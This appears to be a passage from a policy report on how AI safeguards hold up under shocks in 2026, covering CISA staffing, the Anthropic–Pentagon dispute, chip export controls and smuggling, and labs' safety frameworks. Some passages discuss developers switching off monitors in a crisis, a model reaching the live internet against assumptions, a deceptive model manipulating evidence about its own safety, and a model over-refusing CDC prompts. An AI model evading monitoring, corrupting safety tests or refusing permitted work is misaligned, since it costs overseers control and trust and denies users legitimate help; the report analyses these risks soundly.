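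The number of people CISA lost permanently is less clear. The Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown* quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin saying CISA was "down 1,100 people", and attributes the loss to the shutdown. That seems too high, since CISA still had nearly 2,400 employees in late March, more than five weeks into the lapse. Mullin may have been counting vacancies, or losses since early 2025, before the efficiency drive.

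### Can any attack be traced to the gap?

Cyberattacks rose as soon as the war began. The security firm CrowdStrike saw a surge in attacks by pro-Iranian Russian hackers between February 28 and March 2, according to S&P Global. One group claimed to have broken into industrial control systems at several American organizations, but CrowdStrike had not been able to verify the claim. Cyberattacks by Iran's Revolutionary Guard were limited at first, apparently because it was concentrating on drones and rockets.

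The most damaging attack hit Stryker. Semafor reported that hackers wiped 200,000 devices and stole large amounts of data, and that the attack delayed surgeries. Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility. On March 27, two days after Andersen's warning to Congress, hackers claimed to have broken into FBI Director Kash Patel's personal email, and the FBI confirmed the attack.

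Neither case can be traced to the furloughs. Patel's personal email was not part of the federal networks that CISA defends. Stryker is a private company that runs its own defenses, and CISA could at most advise it. Blaming the staffing gap would require evidence that a fully staffed CISA would have warned Stryker about the weakness the hackers used, and that Stryker would have fixed it in time. Semafor describes the attack and the furloughs together but offers no evidence that the furloughs led to the attack.

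The timing suggests that the war caused the surge in attacks, which started on the day of the first air strikes, not two weeks earlier when CISA's staff were furloughed. Israel had no such shutdown, and cyberattacks there rose by 700% in the two days after it struck Iran in 2025. The war therefore increased the demand on a safeguard that was already weak for other reasons. The furloughs could still have made attacks more successful or slowed the response to them. The effects of missed prevention are also slow to appear. A hospital that didn't get a security assessment in March might suffer for it in the fall, when few people would make the connection.

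Some of CISA's partners had prepared for its absence. The American Gas Association, a trade group for gas utilities, told S&P Global that it had learned from the staff cuts of 2025 not to rely solely on the government. It had reviewed which federal programs its members used and looked for ways to replace them. The cuts, an earlier and milder shock, had prompted some of the adaptation that critics of the polycrisis idea would expect. But many smaller organizations lack the trade groups and security money that utilities have.

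### The safeguards on the military's Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed account of the Anthropic dispute. It describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, automated safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy.

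The Pentagon used a separate version called Claude Gov, on which the second and third layers were much weaker. Its monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The usage policy allowed activities including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare by contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

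In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

At a meeting on February 24, the same day that Anthropic relaxed its safety framework, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it gave in by February 27. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. This second threat implied that Claude was indispensable, which contradicted the first threat's premise that it was too dangerous to use.

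Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Several agencies cut off access within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work involving Claude.

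Hendrix (2026), in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, cites a March 4 Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in the war against Iran. That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed that the two sides were "very close". Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that justified calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

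An army at war can't replace its software immediately, so continuing to use it during the phase-out wasn't necessarily hypocritical. But that continued use is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear that Anthropic might sabotage the software during an operation.

### Who should be able to say no?

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier with its own rules has a veto over them. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. In a fast-moving operation, that call could come too late.

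Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough protection. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The disagreement is partly about whether a safeguard should fail closed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. By the calculation used earlier for YouTube's removals, a war favors fewer automatic stops because wrongful ones do much more harm. But a wrong decision by an autonomous weapon can kill people and cannot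 be undone, so failing to stop one can also do great harm.

The fear of an overcautious model had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The fear of remote sabotage had much less basis, since Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

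### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On March 26, Judge Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation under the first law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On April 8, a panel of three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during "an active military conflict".

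This is the clearest sign that the war itself weakened a check on the government. But the court in San Francisco had granted its injunction during the war, so not every judge deferred to the Pentagon.

The final judgments split the same way. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust of the company. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

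The different wording of the laws explains part of the split. The first covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second, as the majority in Washington read it, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic can't change an installed model, but it trains each new version, and the majority said the military could not be expected to keep using old ones forever.

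This reading seems very broad. Every AI developer shapes its model's behavior through training, and most set usage rules, so almost any of them could count as a risk if the Pentagon disliked those rules. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued similarly in dissent that the law targets deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label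 Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The government-wide ban on Anthropic is no longer in force.

### What other AI companies agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

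Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival and was writing to staff during a crisis, so the remark is weak evidence about the deal. A technical safeguard could be stronger than Anthropic's bans, which relied on the customer to comply. That would depend on whether the safeguard could block a forbidden use, and whether OpenAI or the Pentagon controlled it.

Hegseth's January order covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so other companies that signed new ones presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause too. Some OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Groups of former judges and retired senior officers also filed in support of Anthropic.

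### The government's AI testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests advanced AI models for the US government. It belongs to the Commerce Department, so the February lapse, which affected only Homeland Security, did not cut off its funding. The 43-day shutdown in the fall of 2025 was much broader and included the Commerce Department. Separate budgets protect an agency from a dispute over another agency's funding, but not from a shutdown of the whole government. It is also hard to tell from a budget how many testers were at work or what else their managers had to deal with.

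The dispute with Anthropic threatened testing in a different way in February. Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology, and under a strict reading, the order would have prevented government testers from running Claude. Judge Lin found that the Commerce Department had taken steps to comply, but she did not find that it had made a final decision.

Other contacts between Anthropic and the government soon resumed. Before Anthropic made its new model Mythos available outside the company in April, it briefed senior officials at several agencies. Around the same time, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model. The injunction had suspended the ban by then, so it's hard to know how much of this cooperation would have happened if the ban had still been in force.

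### How much protection did the refusal and the courts provide?

Anthropic maintained its refusal through the threats, the designation and the start of a war. The company estimated that restoring the blocked measures would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, and 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers. This cost of refusing was a safety tax imposed by a government, whereas earlier examples came from competition or a shortage of money.

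Several agencies cut off Claude on February 27, but the courts did not issue an injunction until almost four weeks later. The injunction then protected Anthropic for five months, until the August judgment. The courts protected the company's right to refuse without punishment, but not the two limits themselves. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

A supplier's refusal is an unusual safeguard because adding suppliers, unlike adding backups, weakens it. The military needs only one company to agree. Suppose there are five capable suppliers and each has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is only 33%.

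The suppliers are also unlikely to decide independently. All of them saw what happened to Anthropic, and Henderson warned that its replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. A legal ban would not depend on every supplier refusing those demands, but Congress would have to pass it, and courts would have to be willing to enforce it if the government tried to ignore it during a war.

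## Export controls on AI chips during the US–China trade conflict

In January 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use, the Commerce Department relaxed its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These export controls, the government's part of the compute layer, had become a bargaining tool in the US–China trade conflict.

### Which chips and which buyers

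The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the controls. Anyone sending a covered chip to a restricted buyer needs a BIS license. BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to the most powerful chips, meaning it normally refuses a license, but decides case by case for some weaker ones.

The main measure of a chip's power is its total processing performance, or TPP:

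TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | License required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

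BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and also limits their memory speed. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and it can send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

The controls cover companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia counts as Chinese. Until recently, that company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data center. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that rents a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined total processing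 performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach it. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

The same rule requires licenses for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

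BIS can investigate a buyer before granting a license and visit afterwards to check that the chips are still there, though visits in China need the Chinese government's cooperation. Apart from these checks, BIS relies heavily on exporters to vet their customers. For H200s, an independent American laboratory must also test samples before shipment, but the tests can only confirm what the chips are and can't show who will end up using them.

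### What the controls are for

BIS (2023) said the controls were meant to limit China's ability to modernize its military. The 2026 rule on remote access also lists more specific risks, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. The controls contribute to AI safety indirectly. A developer without enough chips can't train the most capable models, which mostly helps by reducing the demands on other safeguards.

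The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, came closer to making safety a condition of sale. It was meant to give buyers access to chips and models if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The conditions for H200 sales concern American supply, chip performance, military use and unauthorized access. BIS's summary doesn't mention safety tests for the models that buyers train.

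Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes that strict controls serve American security. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argues that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first. Another objection is that controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that they were already winning that market by August 2026, although China's own import restrictions also helped them.

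A third worry is that a country that fears falling behind will take more risks to catch up. Supporters can reply that a larger lead gives American developers time to be careful, though the controls don't require them to use it that way. Nobody has measured either effect, so the controls' value for safety is largely a matter of judgment.

### How the chips became part of a trade deal

| Date | United States | China |
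|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | Requires licenses to export seven rare earths |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Discourages companies from buying the H20 |
| September 29, 2025 | Extends restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies | |
| October 9, 2025 | | Announces much broader rare-earth controls |
| November 10, 2025 | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |
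| December 8, 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese buyers may have the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue | |
| January 15, 2026 | Begins case-by-case review for the H200 | |
| August 2026 | | Lets in limited numbers of H200s |
| November 9–10, 2026 | Extends its suspension to January 10, 2027 | Extends its suspension to January 10, 2027 |
| November 19, 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | |

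Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay just under the limits set in 2023. The government restricted it and then relented, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

Rare earths gave China a strong bargaining position. They go into the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to the news site Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States was therefore weighing the security benefits of chip controls against its military's need for rare earths, as well as against economic interests.

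The Entity List is BIS's list of organizations that exporters may supply only with a license. Listed companies could get around this requirement by buying through subsidiaries with different names. The "Affiliates Rule", introduced in September, automatically covered any company in which one or more listed companies held a combined stake of at least half. China announced its broader rare-earth controls ten days later. The timing suggests retaliation, in which case tightening this safeguard helped provoke the shock that led to the rule's suspension.

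### What each side suspended

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the terms of the truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in South Korea. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule, cut certain tariffs by ten percentage points and hold off on measures against Chinese shipping. China would suspend its October rare-earth controls and its retaliatory tariffs, act against fentanyl ingredients and buy American soybeans. The list shows that suspending the Affiliates Rule was part of the deal, but not which Chinese concessions were made in return for it.

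| Measure | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| China's ban on "dual-use" exports (with civilian and military uses) to 16 US organizations | Suspended for two months from November 10; sellers need licenses |
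| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | In force |
| US licensing of advanced AI chips | In force, with easier terms for the H200 and similar chips |

The dates for the Chinese measures come from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The White House had promised that China would go further and "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. Global Rift reports that exporters still need a separate license for each sale of the seven metals restricted in April 2025.

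BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the US restrictions and set them to return automatically on November 10, 2026. This is a sensible way to make a suspended safeguard fail closed, but it works only if nobody keeps renewing the suspension. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months without giving a reason.

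The suspension probably mattered less for AI chips than for other goods, because Chinese companies' subsidiaries already needed a license for advanced chips. BIS expected to receive 245 fewer license applications over the year.

The H200 decision mattered more for AI, but it isn't on the White House's list. It came a month after the truce and after months of lobbying by Huang, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

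### Approved chips that China didn't take

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list them as "Approved, not shipped". In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the quantity delivered was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

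China was holding back many of the approved chips. James describes American allowances of up to 100,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Even at an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that is fewer than 100,000 chips, or about a ninth of the number approved. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

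For much of 2026, China's wish to build its own chips restricted the supply more than American licensing did. Washington does not control this safeguard, which could disappear if Beijing decided it needed the computing power.

### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. BIS had approved the legal sale of about six times that many chips within six months. If China had accepted them all, the licensing decision would have mattered far more than smuggling.

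On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors described the chips as a danger to national security, but later the same day Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other, since the government at least knows who the buyer is in a licensed sale.

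Much of the December 2026 testimony concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire (2026) describes the case in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing largely on New York Times reporting. In the fall of 2023, the United States extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. Three weeks later, a newly created Singaporean company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, for which it needed no license because on paper it was Singaporean.

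Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suggests one may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Selling chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States does not require a license.

People often use "smuggling" for three different problems. Someone can carry chips illegally into China, buy them through a company that hides its Chinese ownership, or leave them in Singapore and rent them to Chinese customers. Tracking a chip's location helps with the first problem but does little about the other two.

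### What Nvidia and the government say

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he now believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. He said this happens further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold the chips to computer makers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said that Nvidia had complied with the law and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators questioned him about a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he said he had never given the executive confidential information.

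Nvidia has created new compliance posts and a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which helps locate chips. But Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries may not accept the tool, and those with something to hide seem least likely to. The Justice Department said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The White House said its policy had always been that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators and not to "Chinese shell companies".

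McGuire, a critic, sees at least a "massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia, but the investigation is unfinished and it remains unknown how many chips reached China through Megaspeed. His broader point, which doesn't depend on that number, is that the government has left much of the enforcement to companies that earn money from each sale, and even an honest exporter may know little about its customers' customers.

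### Lost capacity or a deliberate trade?

BIS was understaffed long before the truce. Its budget was about $191 million in 2025, and the Center for a New American Security counted one officer responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. The administration asked Congress for a large budget increase for 2026, which suggests it wasn't trying to underfund the agency.

When there are too few staff to process license applications, the chips stay where they are, so licensing fails closed. A shortage of inspectors has the opposite effect, because chips may move on unnoticed if nobody visits the buyer. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at BIS had left thousands of applications waiting, in what one official called the longest backlog in more than 30 years. That backlog would have delayed sales to China too.

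It's also unclear how many checks on buyers BIS missed during the 43-day government shutdown that fall. BIS normally stops most licensing during a shutdown but keeps its criminal investigators at work. It still filed the suspension of the Affiliates Rule on November 10, two days before the government reopened.

The relaxations themselves were deliberate. The White House included the Affiliates Rule in a trade agreement, and Trump announced the H200 decision. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve those sales faster. The government said the trade deal would protect the economy and national security, and that the H200 rule would support American leadership in AI while giving American customers priority. It also had a financial motive, since it would receive a share of the H200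 revenue.

The US chose to weaken its export rules because of the trade conflict, but enforcement was weak mainly because BIS already lacked capacity. Megaspeed, for example, got its certification in 2023, well before the conflict. The weaker rules also make enforcement harder, because while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS has to find and list each suspicious subsidiary separately, which takes staff it doesn't have.

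It is harder to say whether the trade was a bad one. A long rare-earth shortage could have stopped American car and weapons factories, and a one-year suspension involving 245 license applications seems a modest concession to avoid that. The precedent may do more harm, because China now knows that threatening the supply of rare earths can get an American control suspended. The short extensions also reopen the question every few months.

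The controls also tightened. The rule on remote access came within days of Huang's temporary resignation and a new New York Times report on Megaspeed, though lawyers had expected parts of it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen that before. The White House may have distrusted BIS or wanted to move faster. Either way, the political will to act mattered more than BIS's capacity.

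Congress could make the controls harder to trade away. McGuire expects it to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the limits on Blackwell chip sales to China into law for at least 18 months.

### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's advanced chips. It has begun producing some in Arizona, but most of its leading factories are in Taiwan, so a blockade or invasion could stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips. This effect on supply is inferred from where the factories are, since no such war has happened.

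A loss of supply would stop computing power from growing, but the chips already in data centers would keep running. Suppose the world's AI computing power would otherwise have doubled within a year, and that danger rises in proportion to it. A year into the war, the load would be half what it would have been. By the calculation used earlier for market crashes, that would offset at most a doubling of the chance that all safeguards fail together, and there would be no offset on the first day of the war.

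Pressure to race could start immediately. Both governments would want AI for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests they would have little patience with a supplier's limits. A developer that couldn't buy chips would look for ways to free up the computing power it already had. If monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the model it watches, switching it off would let the developer run the model 20% more on the same machines. In peacetime, a company can get that extra capacity from its next delivery of chips.

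The export controls would probably become stricter on paper, because Washington would have little reason to license sales to an enemy. But they work by withholding chips that America and its allies have more of. Factories on the Chinese mainland could keep producing unless the war damaged them or cut off their supplies. If they kept producing, China's share of the world's new chips would rise even if no rule were relaxed. Chips already in Southeast Asia would become more valuable, and smuggling them would become more profitable.

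If hardly any new chips were being made, governments might find it easier to keep track of the existing ones, which any agreement to limit dangerous training would require. But two countries at war seem unlikely to sign such an agreement quickly, whereas a developer could switch off its monitors within hours.

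## What AI companies' safety frameworks and the law require when conditions worsen

A developer's own safety framework or the law could stop it from switching off its monitors in a crisis. But both mostly set rules for what happens as models become more capable, and have far fewer rules for when a company runs short of staff, money or computing power.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
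| Is there a minimum number of safety staff, or a continuity plan? | No, but one officer must oversee "sufficient resources" | No |
| Is there a rule for when monitoring is down? | No; Anthropic reports temporary lapses afterwards | Partly; research models stop if the halt system fails |
| Can requirements loosen because of rivals or governments? | Yes; the firmest promises to delay depend on rivals | Yes, if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards |
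| Who checks from outside? | Reviewers of some risk reports, a roughly yearly review of procedures, and embedded evaluators | Four organizations, in a pilot |
| Must the company test whether safeguards fail together? | No | No, though it designed the halt system to outlast other failures |

Most of the Anthropic column comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The OpenAI column comes mainly from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and the rest comes from later announcements. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023.

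### Staff, lapses and joint failure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to keep one safety position filled, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out. The policy does not specify how many people must be available to investigate an alert at night or during a pandemic. Smaller provisions protect against the absence of any one person. Employees can report violations to more than one recipient, and at least 200 employees receive each risk report unredacted.

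Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months. They describe the company's safeguards, and Anthropic promises either to keep the safeguards as described or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk, but this promise doesn't cover temporary changes. Running a monitor at half strength for a month during a war would presumably count as a temporary change.

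Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the monitor weakened the day after that date, the public might not hear of it until the next report, which could appear about seven months later.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the few people who would have to find money in a funding crisis also decide on safeguards, and therefore how much to spend on safety. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. Leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases.

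Neither company has to check whether one event could disable several of its safeguards. Anthropic comes closest, recommending that all developers of AI that can automate AI research consider whether the system has manipulated much of the evidence about its own safety. Such manipulation would be a common cause of failure, since one deceptive model could corrupt several tests at once. But the recommendation concerns a shock from inside the company and doesn't extend to a power cut or a mass resignation.

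OpenAI is working toward "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an aspiration and sets out early guidelines. A safety case would be a natural place to examine joint failure, because it has to list what the company is relying on. For one training run that month, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was false. Testing for joint failure would have meant looking for anything that could make both assumptions false at once.

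Other developers have promised less. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed a model to lie up to half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark, which leaves little room to loosen the standard in a crisis.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter policy, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

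Version 3.0, published on February 24, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
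- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Requirements beyond one company.** The safeguards for the most capable future models might be impossible without help. A RAND report calls the strictest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That seems right, because an openly weaker promise is at least easier for outsiders to assess than a strong one with an undemanding definition.

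Version 3.0 came out on the day of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. The ultimatum can't have caused a complete rewrite published the same day, though the dispute that led to the ultimatum was already months old. Anthropic attributed the rewrite to slow-moving conditions, not shocks. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in a year when AI investment was booming, so the commitment might not have lasted through a crash either.

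Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had stated in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

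This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it does little to ease the worry about crises, because it means the old policy was never as firm as it looked. A commitment to pause protects people mainly when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to revise the commitment.

Anthropic had narrowed a requirement before. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument may be correct, but the timing shows why outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company changed a rule because it had learned more or because the old rule was inconvenient.

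### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide list is more demanding, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it unless others do. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it publicly grades itself. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by people or models. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", so if it misses one, it is only obliged to admit it.

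The new policy is stricter in one respect that matters for shocks. If a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead with a risky model is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its rivals. The company can still loosen its standards in a race, but the chief executive can't do so without the board and the trust knowing.

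Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2) | Clarifies that Anthropic may pause even where no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 (April 29) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (May 26) | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 (July 8) | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff see full risk reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

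Some of these changes strengthened outside checks, and others reduced what people inside the company could see. A policy that changes this often can respond quickly to new lessons, but it can also respond quickly to pressure. In both cases, the formal procedure is for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose a change and for the board to approve it after consulting the trust.

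Under the July definition, one way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI to make overall progress about twice as fast as before. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it by as much. A blockade of Taiwan could be such a factor if it cut the supply of chips. Overall progress might then look normal while AI did most of the research, and it could jump when supplies returned. The threshold would still be crossed if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

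Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The policy does not address whether a slowdown could take the company back below the threshold.

### A promise that depends on every rival

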